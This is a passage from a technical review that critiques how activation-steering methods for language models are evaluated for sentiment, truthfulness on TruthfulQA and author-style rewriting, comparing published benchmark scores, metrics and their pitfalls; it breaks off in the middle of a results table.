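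The unsteered scores show the combined effect. With no intervention, OPT had a disfluency of 9.38 in the ActAdd paper and 49.6 in the PREADD paper, so most of the apparent gap between the methods existed before either was applied. Turner and colleagues describe PREADD's fluency as seven times worse, which is roughly the ratio of its score to their own unsteered baseline. Relative to each paper's own baseline, PREADD raised perplexity by about 35%, while ActAdd more than doubled it. A proportional increase may not mean the same thing under different sampling settings, so this doesn't prove that PREADD produces better text, but it removes the main evidence that ActAdd does.

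The success baselines also differ, at 0.445 and 0.141. Turner and colleagues noticed this, and the difference persisted when they tried the earlier paper's sampling settings. The classifiers are another possible cause, since Pei and colleagues used a version of BERT tuned on IMDb reviews. Combining the two sets of results produces misleading comparisons. In the combined table, prompting OPT for positive text scores 0.365, below the 0.445 for OPT without a prompt, although prompting more than doubled the success rate in the original experiment.

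Turner and colleagues write that only one method beat ActAdd in the positive-to-negative direction, and that it did so with a large loss of fluency. But in their table, FUDGE has a success rate of 0.532, compared with 0.432 for ActAdd on OPT, and almost the same disfluency (25.1 for FUDGE and 24.2 for ActAdd). FUDGE's relevance was lower, but its numbers are also taken from other work, so even this comparison is uncertain.

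The researchers ran significance tests against the next-best method, but these tests account only for random variation, not for differences in model, classifier or sampling rule. Ranking ActAdd against PREADD would require running both under the same set-up.

### Positive words or a positive opinion

Even a fair comparison between methods would leave it unclear what the classifier's labels measure, because the classifier gives one label to the whole text and doesn't identify what the praise refers to. For example, an invented review that begins "Two hours in, I was still waiting for the story to start" could continue "so I left and had a wonderful dinner with friends I love." A sentiment classifier would probably label this continuation as positive, although the reviewer disliked the film enough to walk out.

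A vector made from "Love" and "Hate" seems especially likely to cause this problem, because it may push the model towards writing about love. Turner and colleagues give an example from an older LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters. Given "I hate you because," the steered model called the person "the best person in my life," then moved on to how love is a gift from God and how hard it is to find. The text became positive about the person, but within a sentence it was no longer about them. This is one selected example, so it shows only that such drift can happen.

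The relevance score might catch some of these cases, but it could miss praise for a different film if that praise is close in meaning to the opening. Turner and colleagues also report success and relevance only as separate averages, so the continuations that counted as positive may be the same ones that were no longer about the film under review.

A better check is to have people or a judge model read each continuation and decide whether it is still about the film and what opinion of the film it expresses. A continuation would count as a success only if it is still about the film and the opinion has changed. Checking a few hundred outputs this way would show roughly how much the classifier's success rate overstates the real one.

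### Sentiment in summaries

Invented praise is an error in a summary but not in the continuation of a review, where the model has to make things up. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries of news articles, chat conversations and scientific papers, which let them look for changes in the facts as well as the tone.

One study computed difference-of-means vectors from 100 pairs of texts written to differ mainly in sentiment, and tested them on 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Most settings used 250 documents. The study measured sentiment with VADER, which looks up words in a list of sentiment scores, and with a neural classifier. The two gave similar results, and average sentiment rose steadily with steering strength.

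For the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, the researchers compared steering to a prompt that asked for an optimistic or pessimistic emphasis. The scores below are averages for news summaries, and positive numbers indicate positive sentiment. A neutral prompt without steering scored −0.08.

| Method | Towards negative | Towards positive |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Steering at strength 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
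| Steering at strength 2 | −0.55 | 0.79 |

At strength 1, steering did about as well as prompting, and at strength 2 it had a much larger effect. But prompting was least effective on this model. On larger models, prompting and steering had similar effects, and prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries.

Strong steering lowered the quality of the summaries. Braun and colleagues compared them with human-written references and also measured perplexity and repetition. When they steered sentiment in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the summaries matched the references about equally well at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and less well beyond that. Across all models, quality dropped substantially past a strength of 2 in either direction.

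As the steering strength increased, the models invented facts that suited the requested tone. Positive steering sometimes added good news that wasn't in the article, and negative steering added unpleasant details. At still higher strengths, the text broke down into repeated words associated with the target sentiment. In larger models, both problems appeared only at higher strengths.

The first stage is harder to evaluate because a fluent summary with a made-up happy ending would score well on sentiment and perplexity, and might still share most of its words with the reference. Sentiment steering caused far more of these inventions than readability steering did, perhaps because simpler wording doesn't require different events. A news report about a factory closure, by contrast, contains little good news for an accurate summary to emphasise. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic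 metrics can miss subtle inventions, so the sentiment scores at high steering strengths include an unknown amount of fabrication.

Combining a prompt with steering reduced the steering strength needed. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the combination moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction at a strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed about 1.5. The advantage shrank at higher strengths, where the combination also damaged the text more than steering alone. Braun and colleagues still judge the combination the best compromise at moderate strengths. An evaluation should include the combined condition, because anyone who can edit the prompt needs to know how much steering adds to a good prompt.

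They also tried turning the vector off at any token where the model's activation was already further in the target direction than the average positive example's. This preserved text quality but weakened control, so it was another trade-off between the two.

Sentiment steering had few effects on the other measured properties. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards toxic language made the summaries more negative, but steering sentiment didn't noticeably change their toxicity. Testing only one of these effects could have given the wrong idea of how closely the two properties are linked.

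### More specific requests

All of these tests require text that is positive or negative overall. People often want something more specific, such as a celebratory tone or a particular expression. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that specifies the same sentiment at three levels of detail. In one example, the first level requires high enthusiasm, the second requires enthusiasm expressed through celebratory emphasis, and the third requires the word "hooray."

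SteerEval has eight sentiment targets at each level. For every target, the steering methods learn from 70 questions, each paired with one answer that fits the target and one that does the opposite. The models then answer 30 new questions. The researchers had a language model rewrite the questions so that their wording wouldn't hint at the target. GPT-4.1 mini rates how well each response expresses the target, from 0 to 4.

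The table gives the average of these ratings over three models: Gemma-2 (9 billion parameters), Qwen-2.5 (7 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The RePS method learns its steering vector by training on the paired answers.

| Method | Broad sentiment | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Prompt | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.44 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.04 | 3.09 | 2.61 |
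| Difference-of-means vector | 2.62 | 2.50 | 0.03 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.69 | 1.21 |

The researchers conclude that control often weakens as requests become more specific. For sentiment, nearly all of the weakening happens between manner of expression and exact wording. The difference-of-means vector gained 1.51 points over the unsteered model for broad sentiment, 1.53 for manner of expression, and close to zero for exact wording.

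RePS also adds a single vector at one layer, and it sometimes produced the required wording. The difference-of-means vector's failure must therefore come at least partly from the method used to find its direction. Averaging whole answers may capture their shared tone but lose a word that each answer contains only once. Stronger steering didn't solve the problem. In the researchers' examples, the required wording was often missing even when the text had started to deteriorate.

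Prompting was more dependable than steering. RePS matched it for broad sentiment on the ratings above, but steered responses followed the question less closely. On the harmonic mean of the ratings for sentiment, instruction following and fluency, a plain prompt averaged 3.15 for broad sentiment, compared with 2.92 for RePS and 2.69 for the difference-of-means vector. For exact wording, the averages were 2.79, 1.18 and 0.03 respectively.

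The judge's ratings seem reliable enough to support these differences. On 432 responses from all parts of the benchmark, their correlation with human ratings was 0.81 for the broadest targets and 0.96 for exact wording, where a reader only has to check for the required words.

That also limits what we can learn about sentiment from the steepest drop. A response can be enthusiastic without containing "hooray," or use the word sarcastically. The last level tests whether a vector can force a particular piece of text, and an instruction is a more natural tool for that. The middle level is closer to what someone would want from finer control of sentiment, and steering worked fairly well there, though it was tested on only eight targets and in single replies rather than longer conversations.

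## Testing whether answers become more truthful

A classifier can label the sentiment of a film review from the text alone, but checking whether an answer is true requires outside information, because a false answer can be as fluent and relevant as a true one. Most steering papers get that information from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that Lin and colleagues built around common misconceptions.

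### What TruthfulQA covers

The questions fall into 38 categories, such as health, law, conspiracy theories and stereotypes. Each question has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers, and one of the true answers is marked as the best.

Li and colleagues stress that the dataset covers only one aspect of truth, the avoidance of common human misconceptions. A high score therefore does not show that a model has broad factual knowledge. A model could avoid every popular myth and still not know which river flows through Prague. Low scores are also possible for a well-informed model if it repeats what people commonly say.

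A model can also often answer TruthfulQA questions correctly by denying whatever they suggest, because many of them invite a false belief. "Nothing happens" is a good answer to a question about broken mirrors, but denial doesn't help with a question that asks for a fact, such as the name of a river. A steering vector that made a model more inclined to deny things could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score without improving its access to facts. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them.

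### The multiple-choice scores

Two of the usual scores, MC1 and MC2, don't require the model to write anything. The evaluator computes the probability that the model would give each reference answer, word for word, in reply to the question. For MC1, the evaluator compares the best true answer with the false ones. The question scores 1 if the true answer has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. MC2 uses all the true answers:

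MC2 = total probability of the true answers / total probability of all the answers

Here is an invented example for the question about smashing a mirror.

| Answer | Label | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mirror breaks into pieces | Best true answer | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| You may cut yourself | True | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| You get seven years of bad luck | False | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| Your soul is trapped | False | 0.010 | 0.010 |

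Without steering, the bad-luck answer scores higher than the best true answer, so MC1 is 0. MC2 is 0.050 / 0.100 = 0.50. After steering, MC1 rises to 1, while MC2 rises only to 0.56. Benchmark scores are averages over all the questions, so a modest shift in probability can raise MC1 a lot if the best true and false answers were nearly tied on many questions.

The four answers together have only 10% of the probability, so neither score measures what the model would normally write. An answer's probability also depends on its length. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a five-token answer has a probability of about 0.031 and an eight-token answer about 0.004, whichever is true.

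Some evaluators instead show the model all the options and ask it to choose. This has a different weakness, because the options alone often reveal the answer. In 2025, Alex Turner (a co-developer of ActAdd) and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could identify the right option for nearly 80% of questions without using the question's text. The false options are often variations on one misconception, so the true option tends to be the odd one out.

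Owain Evans, James Chua and Stephanie Lin responded the same year with a binary-choice version, which pairs one true answer with one false answer so that there is no odd one out. They found that models scored about the same on the old and new versions, so models had probably not been using the shortcut much. Guessing gets half of the binary questions right but only about a fifth of the MC1 questions, so the two kinds of score can't be compared directly.

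Li and colleagues score each answer separately, without the alternatives in the model's input, so the score can't depend on how an answer differs from the others. But a steering vector computed from these answers may still capture a pattern that separates true from false answers only in this dataset.

### Scoring written answers

In the other form of the test, the model writes its own answer, and a person or a judge model decides whether it is true and whether it is informative. The combined score is usually called True×Info, a name that can refer to two calculations. Li and colleagues and the later papers discussed below multiply the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones. Lin and colleagues also reported the share of answers that are both true and informative.

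Suppose 60% of a model's answers are true and 80% are informative. The product of the two rates is 48%, but the share of answers that are both true and informative can be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Out of ten answers, only two are uninformative, so at least four of the six true answers must be informative, and all six could be.

Refusals push this share towards the bottom of the range, because "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. They can also inflate the product. For example, a model might give informative answers to 100 questions and get 50 right. If steering then replaces 20 of the false answers with "I have no comment", truthfulness rises from 50% to 70%, informativeness falls from 100% to 80%, and the product rises from 50% to 56%, even though the model still gives only 50 answers that are both true and informative.

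Users who prefer no answer to a wrong one may welcome this change, but the model has not answered any more questions correctly. A paper needs to report the joint share and the number of refusals alongside the product to show what happened.

Hedging is harder to detect. A judge could give full marks to the answer "Some people believe this brings bad luck, though there is no good evidence for it" because it makes no false claim and contains some information. That seems right for a question about a superstition. But if steering also made the model hedge about well-established facts, few TruthfulQA questions would reveal the problem.

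### Inference-time intervention

Most newer papers on truthfulness still compare their methods with inference-time intervention (ITI), which shifts the activations of the attention heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones. To choose the heads, Li and colleagues recorded each head's activation at the end of every question-answer pair. They trained the probes on four-fifths of the pairs and ranked the heads by probe accuracy on the rest. After a search using 81 questions, they chose to steer 48 heads at a strength of 15 standard deviations.

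For the results below, they computed the directions from half of the questions, tested on the other half and then swapped the halves. The model was therefore never tested on a question used to compute its steering vectors, although all the questions came from the same dataset and had the same style. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that other groups had trained to follow instructions. Each cell gives the unsteered score, then the steered one, in per cent.

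| Model | True | True×Info | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

Alpaca's True×Info score, which the abstract calls truthfulness, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Dividing the steered True×Info score by the score for truthfulness alone shows that about 98% of the steered answers were informative, so refusals can't explain much of the gain.

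With ITI, Vicuna's informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%. Even if the true and informative answers overlapped as little as possible, about 72% of the steered answers were both, compared with at most 55.6% without steering. ITI therefore improved Vicuna's score under either definition of True×Info, although some of the rise in truthfulness probably came from refusals.

The multiple-choice scores changed far less. In another experiment, with the original LLaMA model and directions computed from only 5% of the questions, truthfulness rose from 31.6% to 49.1% while the multiple-choice score rose from 25.7% to 25.9%. An evaluator using only multiple choice would have seen almost no effect from ITI.

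In the same experiment, putting example questions and answers in the prompt gave a True×Info score of 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for ITI and 30.5% for the unsteered model. Combining ITI with the example prompt gave 51.4%, about two points more than the prompt alone.

As Li and colleagues raised the steering strength, True×Info rose and then fell, and the model answered "I have no comment" more often. When they steered individual activation entries instead of whole heads, more answers were true (55.3% against 45.1%), but True×Info was lower (39.2% against 42.3%). The KL divergence from the unsteered model was also about seven times as large, so comparing the two approaches on truthfulness alone would hide these drawbacks.

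Side effects were considerable even at the chosen settings. On ordinary web text, the KL divergence was 0.61 for Alpaca and 1.41 for Vicuna. Siu and colleagues' limit of 0.1 would have excluded both, although they measured divergence on instructions rather than web pages.

Li and colleagues then used the directions from TruthfulQA on three other sets of questions, without changing any settings. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on the trivia set TriviaQA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it rose from 35.7% to 40.2%.

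These results suggest that ITI didn't damage the model's knowledge, but they are weak evidence that it makes a model more factual. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the test checked whether the model gave a true answer a higher probability than a false one written by GPT-4, so guessing would score 50%. On Natural Questions, steering raised the score from slightly below 50% to slightly above it. None of the three tests checked whether steering makes the model write correct answers more often.

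### Truthfulness gains and lost knowledge

A comparison in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) shows why a truthfulness score should be paired with a test of general knowledge. The paper introduces A-LQR, a steering method that adapts the linear quadratic regulator from control engineering. This regulator steers a system towards a target while keeping the pushes small, and accounts for how each push will affect later steps. In A-LQR, the steps are the model's layers.

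The method starts with a difference-of-means vector at every layer, computed from true and false answers. If v is that vector scaled to length 1, then v · h measures how far the current activation h points in the "true" direction. The operator sets a target t for this value, and the method adds

(t − v · h) K v

to the activation of the latest token. K is a matrix that the researchers compute in advance from a linear approximation of how each layer transforms its input. With a target of 6 and a current value of 4, the multiplier is 2. If the activation is already at 6, the multiplier is 0 and the method adds nothing. A fixed steering vector would push equally hard in both cases.

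The researchers tested seven models on TruthfulQA's written-answer task and on MMLU. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. ODESteer, another recent method, steers in a series of small steps.

| Method | True | Informative | True×Info | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50.62 | 96.08 | 48.64 | 51.94 |
| ITI | 50.18 | 94.74 | 47.54 | 53.98 |
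| ActAdd | 67.94 | 86.80 | 58.98 | 35.34 |
| ODESteer | 66.24 | 95.86 | 63.50 | 52.92 |
| A-LQR | 73.17 | 92.68 | 67.81 | 48.76 |

ActAdd scores slightly higher than ODESteer on truthfulness but lower on True×Info. The gap is much larger on MMLU, where ActAdd lowered the model's score by 16.6 points. Since guessing on four-option questions scores 25%, the model lost about three-fifths of its advantage over chance. The informativeness score barely reflected this loss, because most of the model's TruthfulQA answers were still informative.

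Avoiding a myth may take less knowledge than picking the right answer in law or chemistry, and a vague or negative reply may be enough. This could explain how a model became more truthful while losing so much of its ability to answer exam questions, but we can't tell from the scores whether this happened. ActAdd also lowered MMLU scores on the five other models for which the researchers report its results. They give no ActAdd result for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B.

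A-LQR had the highest True×Info on six of the seven models, but it lowered MMLU on some models. On Gemma-2-2B, its MMLU score was about 3 points below the unsteered model's, which is close to the variation between runs. The loss was clearer on the two largest models. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, A-LQR raised True×Info from 53.17 to 76.28 and lowered MMLU from 78.80 to 71.66. Many users would prefer ODESteer's trade-off, which was a True×Info of 71.56 with MMLU at 78.08.

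ITI raised True×Info on four models and lowered it on three, so its success on Alpaca and Vicuna didn't carry over reliably to newer models.

The size of all these gains is uncertain because Skifstad and colleagues may have built their steering vectors from answers to the test questions. They took the true and false answers from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice set and tested on its written-answer set, which contains the same questions, and their description of the experiment doesn't mention holding any out. This should affect the ranking of methods less than the size of the gains, since the competing methods that learn from contrasting examples used the same data. The paper's table also gives identical truthfulness results on two different models for Linear-AcT, and likewise for PID-AcT. At least some of those entries must be copying errors, so the table above omits them.

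### Steering only when needed

A model that already answers half of the questions correctly doesn't need steering on all of them. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to decide when to steer. After each token, probes on 24 attention heads estimate the probability that the answer so far is untruthful. If the average exceeds a threshold, set between 0.4 and 0.5, the method deletes the last ten tokens and regenerates them with steering on. The steering strength is proportional to the estimated probability.

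They tested the method on Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Method | True | Informative | True×Info |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 66.83 | 99.51 | 66.50 |
| CAA | 71.60 | 83.84 | 60.03 |
| ITI | 94.49 | 80.55 | 76.11 |
| Conditional steering | 93.88 | 85.81 | 80.56 |

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) made more answers true but lowered True×Info because it made so many answers uninformative. Conditional steering was about as truthful as ITI and somewhat more informative, but about 14% of its answers were still uninformative, compared with 0.5% without steering.

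Most of the benefit depended on rewriting the deleted tokens. When Cheng and colleagues kept those tokens and steered only what came next, True×Info fell to 62.11, below the unsteered model. The model may already have written the false claim by the time the probes trigger steering. Adjusting the steering strength to the estimated probability mattered less. A fixed strength, still applied only when the probes triggered it, scored slightly higher on written answers, at 82.08, but lower on multiple choice.

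### Choosing heads and changing the judge

ITI ranks attention heads with linear probes, which can miss heads that encode truthfulness nonlinearly. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the probe with a small network that compresses a head's activation into a sequence of eight codes, each from a list of 32. Training encourages true and false answers to receive different codes. Two more small networks learn which sequences are typical of true and false answers, and a head ranks highly if their predictions separate the two groups well. The method then shifts the best 48 heads along difference-of-means vectors, as ITI does, with larger shifts for higher-ranked heads.

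The table shows MC1 scores on seven models.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 25.46 | 27.42 | 34.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.89 | 32.90 | 39.29 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 28.52 | 32.80 | 36.97 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.38 | 35.01 | 38.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.56 | 36.71 | 42.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.53 | 30.72 | 45.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 40.21 | 24.48 | 44.43 |

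REAL improved on the unsteered model every time, by between 3 and 12 points. The largest improvement in the abstract, 81.5%, is relative to ITI on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, where ITI had cut the score from 40.21 to 24.48. REAL scored 4.2 points higher than the unsteered model there, a gain of about 10%.

ITI lowered the score on four of the seven models. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the drops on Qwen and Llama 3.1 came from grouped-query attention, a newer design in which several heads share some of their computations. The gap between ITI and REAL also depended on steering strength. On Llama 2 7B Chat, ITI scored 35.15 and REAL scored 36.07 when both used a strength of 10. When each used its best strength, ITI still scored 35.15, but REAL scored 42.84.

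For written answers, the researchers used GPT-5 mini as the judge because OpenAI no longer supports the older judge models. They instructed it to rate a refusal as truthful but uninformative, and to rate a correct but bare reply, such as "No, that's false", as uninformative too.

| Model and method | True | Informative | True×Info |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, unsteered | 33.27 | 5.27 | 1.75 |
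| Llama 2 7B Chat, ITI | 54.59 | 6.23 | 3.40 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, REAL | 77.64 | 27.55 | 21.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, unsteered | 76.12 | 22.65 | 17.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, ITI | 57.48 | 25.79 | 14.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, REAL | 80.60 | 39.84 | 32.11 |

Unsteered Llama 2 7B Chat has a True×Info score of 1.75 here and 66.50 in the conditional-steering paper. Cheng and colleagues used judge models based on Llama 2, which rated 99.5% of the chat model's answers informative, while GPT-5 mini rated 5.3% informative. Prompts and output lengths may account for part of the gap, but it is so large that comparing True×Info scores across papers with different judges is meaningless.

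On Qwen, REAL nearly doubled True×Info, but most of that gain came from informativeness. If only truthfulness had changed, the product would have risen from 17.24 to about 18.3. How True×Info is defined also matters much more when scores are this low. The share of answers that were both true and informative could have been anything up to 22.65% without steering, and between 20.44% and 39.84% with REAL. The published percentages are therefore not enough to determine whether that share rose.

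Some evidence suggests that REAL's choice of heads is useful beyond TruthfulQA. Zhan and colleagues reused the heads for two other tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. On MQuAKE, where a question requires combining several facts, accuracy rose from 20.95% to 36.40%, while ITI reached 30.40%. On CLUTRR, which asks about family relationships in a short story, accuracy rose from 38.00% to 51.33%. CLUTRR tests reasoning more than factual knowledge, so these gains may reflect better question answering in general.

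### Detecting truth and producing it

ITI, REAL and conditional steering all rely on a measure of how well activations separate true answers from false ones. But a direction that detects truth well may steer the model poorly. Li and colleagues saw signs of this on LLaMA. Steering along the probe's direction gave a True×Info score of 34.8%, while the difference-of-means direction gave 42.3%. The unsteered model scored 30.5% and a random direction 31.2%. The comparison was not quite fair, because the difference-of-means direction also disturbed the model more, with a KL divergence of 0.27 against 0.06.

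Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, removed that imbalance. They scaled every direction until it caused the same average KL divergence on neutral sentences, and they tested a whole range of directions given by

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

Here v is the difference-of-means vector, Σ describes how much activations vary within the true group and within the false group, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how far to ignore that variation. Suppose v is the vector (3, 1) from the hand calculation at the start, its first entry has a variance of 9 within each group, its second has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. With λ = 0, w points along (0.33, 1), which gives more weight to the second entry because the first varies too much to indicate the property reliably. With λ = 3, both entries have equal weight. As λ grows very large, w approaches the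 direction of (3, 1).

Low values of λ suit detection, which depends on separating the groups cleanly. Steering has to move an activation from one group towards the other, and the difference of means describes that movement directly. In three recent models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the best direction for detecting truthfulness was never the best for steering, which worked better with directions closer to the difference of means. The same pattern appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property (truthfulness or sentiment).

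A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't predict how well steering will work, even when the probe detects the right property. Sadeghi and Becker also note that they computed and tested their truthfulness directions on the same dataset, TruthfulQA. Part of any gain could come from matching the dataset's style.

They then tested whether steering can correct a wrong answer or only suppress it. For each of 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, they took the model's most likely answer and five random samples. An error counted as confident if none of the six answers was correct and at least four of the samples repeated the same wrong answer, and as uncertain if at most two did. They steered the models along a direction for "unknown," computed from questions the model could and could not answer.

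Steering made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on uncertain errors, but only 2 to 5 points more often on confident ones. When the most likely answer was wrong but one of the sampled answers was right, steering rarely led the model to the right answer. TruthfulQA would count the extra refusals as truthful, even though the models gave hardly any more correct answers and still stated nearly all of their confident errors.

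## Testing style transfer

Researchers use the term "style transfer" both for rewriting an existing text and for writing something new in a given style. Konen and colleagues use it only for rewriting, but later papers have used their style vectors as a baseline for both tasks.

### Why the two tasks need different tests

An evaluator can compare a rewrite with the source text and a sample of the target style. These comparisons show whether the rewrite moves closer to the target style, loses the source's style but keeps its meaning, and avoids copying the sample. Newly generated text has no source, so the evaluator can check its style, quality and topic but has to compare it with the unsteered model's answer to find out what else steering changed.

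Good results in generation don't carry over to rewriting, because a model that writes freely can choose content that suits the style. Konen and colleagues asked a model how it defines happiness. It described contentment and a sense of purpose when steered towards modern English, and a soul that "duly commends itself to the Lord" when steered towards Shakespearean English. Both answer the question, but the Shakespearean answer would be a poor rewrite of the modern one because it adds religious belief.

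Good results in rewriting don't show that steering will also work in generation. When rewriting, the model gets the facts and usually their order from the source text, so it doesn't have to organise an argument as the target author would. The source also gives the model an example of the wrong style, so the two tasks may need different steering strengths.

### Early tests on reviews, emotions and Shakespeare

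Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, tested rewriting on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. They trained a vector z to reproduce each Yelp review sentence, then shifted it towards the opposite sentiment:

z′ = z + λ(mean target vector − mean source vector)

Each mean came from 100 sentences, and λ is the steering strength. At λ = 1, the model still wrote "the desserts were very bland." At λ = 1.5, it wrote "the desserts were very tasty." But for "the taste is excellent!", it repeated "bitter" over and over at λ = 1.5 and wrote the fluent "the taste is unpleasant" at λ = 2.

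Subramani and colleagues scored the rewrites with a sentiment classifier and with self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a rewrite shares with its source. Like embedding similarity, self-BLEU gives an unchanged sentence a perfect score. The method did about as well on these measures as earlier systems built for the task, although methods borrowed from machine translation did much better on a different test set.

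Konen and colleagues considered the approach impractical for arbitrary prompts because every new input needed its own training run. They turned to generating text with Alpaca-7B, using style vectors made from Yelp reviews, Reddit comments labelled by emotion (the GoEmotions dataset) and lines of Shakespeare with modern translations. Training produced usable vectors for only 470 Yelp sentences, 89 GoEmotions comments and 491 Shakespeare lines, so for a fair comparison they also computed vectors from activations recorded on the same sets.

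The test used 49 subjective prompts, such as a request to describe a work of art, and 50 factual ones, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" On the subjective prompts, vectors computed from recorded activations changed sentiment more than trained vectors did. The trained vectors also produced nonsense more often, such as a character description that ended up repeating "sadly sadly sadly." On the factual prompts, neither sentiment nor emotion changed much. An average score for styled generation therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts, and adding questions with one short answer will make any method look weaker.

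The Yelp vectors also changed what the model wrote about. When the researchers asked about a typical family's day in 1980 and steered towards positive sentiment, the model described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner. The examples were restaurant reviews, so the vector encoded food as well as praise. For Shakespearean style, the paper's main evidence is examples rather than scores, and the later human ratings of style vectors covered only emotions.

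### Imitating a particular author

The most detailed test of steered rewriting is by Tran and colleagues (September 2026). Their method, Aspect-Aware Activation Steering (A3S), starts with a sample of the target author's writing. The model rewrites the sample four times for each aspect of style, giving it the opposite tone, narrative perspective, structure or use of figurative language. Subtracting the rewrites' average activation from the original's gives one vector per aspect.

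A3S then merges the four vectors, giving more weight to large entries and to aspects that agree with the others. For each source text, it searches for the highest steering strength that doesn't cause repetition, unfinished text or a large departure from the unsteered model's predictions.

Tran and colleagues tested A3S on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, with three datasets:

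- Reddit comments from the Million User Dataset, with 16 texts from each of 15 source authors, all rewritten for each of 15 target authors (3,600 rewrites)
- tweets from the LaMP benchmark, with nine posts as the sample of each target author (1,496 rewrites)
- longer pieces from the LongLaMP benchmark, with one text by the target author as the sample (100 rewrites)

They measured style with three embedding models, LUAR, Style-CAV and StyleDistance. All three aim to place texts in a similar style close together even when the topics differ. If y is the output, t the author's sample and x the source, the scores are

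Towards = (1 + cos(y, t)) / 2

Away = (1 − cos(y, x)) / 2

where cos is the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings. "Towards" measures closeness to the target author and "Away" distance from the source.

Two metrics compared the meaning of the source and the rewrite. One was the similarity of their SBERT embeddings, and the other was the Mutual Implication Score (MIS), which estimates whether each text implies the other. ROUGE measured word overlap with the author's sample to catch copying, and the ratio of output length to source length showed how much the length changed.

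### One rewrite, scored by every metric

One of the published A3S rewrites shows how these metrics can disagree. The source is a football comment arguing that someone wrongly assumes Rooney is for sale, since his manager, Mourinho, clearly thinks he can still play an important part at the club. The target author writes in unpunctuated fragments such as "tss tell us how you really feel lol." A3S produced:

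"you're assuming roonee is on the market lol no u r soooo wrong lol"

The rewrite keeps the accusation but drops the whole argument about Mourinho. The paper gives no scores for single examples, so the results below, except for the length ratio, are inferences from each metric's design.

| Metric | Likely reaction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Towards | High | Lower case, "lol" and text-message spelling resemble the sample |
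| Away | High | The source is a complete, punctuated sentence |
| SBERT | Moderate | The opening and the topic are almost unchanged |
| MIS | Low | The rewrite doesn't imply anything about Mourinho |
| ROUGE with the sample | Low | The two texts share little besides "lol" |
| Length ratio | 0.49 | The rewrite has 66 characters and the source 135 |

A low ROUGE score is good here, so the style and copying results both look excellent. The length ratio suggests that content is missing, but a terse author could say the same thing in half the space. Only MIS directly detects the lost argument. Perplexity would probably be high whether "roonee" is damaged text or part of the style.

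The averages show the same disagreement. Tran and colleagues steered Llama at a range of fixed strengths on Reddit texts set aside for development. Some of the resulting style scores are negative, which the Towards formula can't produce, so they must be plain cosines.

| Strength | LUAR | Style-CAV | StyleDistance | SBERT | MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137 | −0.196 | 0.625 | 0.807 | 0.724 |
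| 0.3 | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.708 | 0.910 | 0.901 |
| 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.409 | 0.752 | 0.761 | 0.704 |
| 0.7 | 0.312 | 0.344 | 0.715 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.311 | 0.691 | 0.296 | 0.348 |
| Chosen for each text | 0.303 | 0.480 | 0.753 | 0.694 | 0.643 |

LUAR kept rising with steering strength, even as the rewrites lost their meaning. An evaluator who chose the strength by LUAR alone would pick 0.9, where SBERT had fallen to 0.296. Style-CAV and StyleDistance peaked at 0.5, where both meaning scores were well below their values at 0.3. Choosing the strength for each text gave the best Style-CAV score but preserved somewhat less meaning than a fixed strength of 0.5.

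### Results against other steering methods

The next table gives the Towards scores on the test sets, along with SBERT and the average length ratio. All steering methods use Qwen. Global steering computes one vector for the whole style by contrasting the author's sample with neutral rewrites. TinyStyler is a separate model trained specifically for style transfer.

| Dataset and method | LUAR | Style-CAV | StyleDistance | SBERT | Length ratio |
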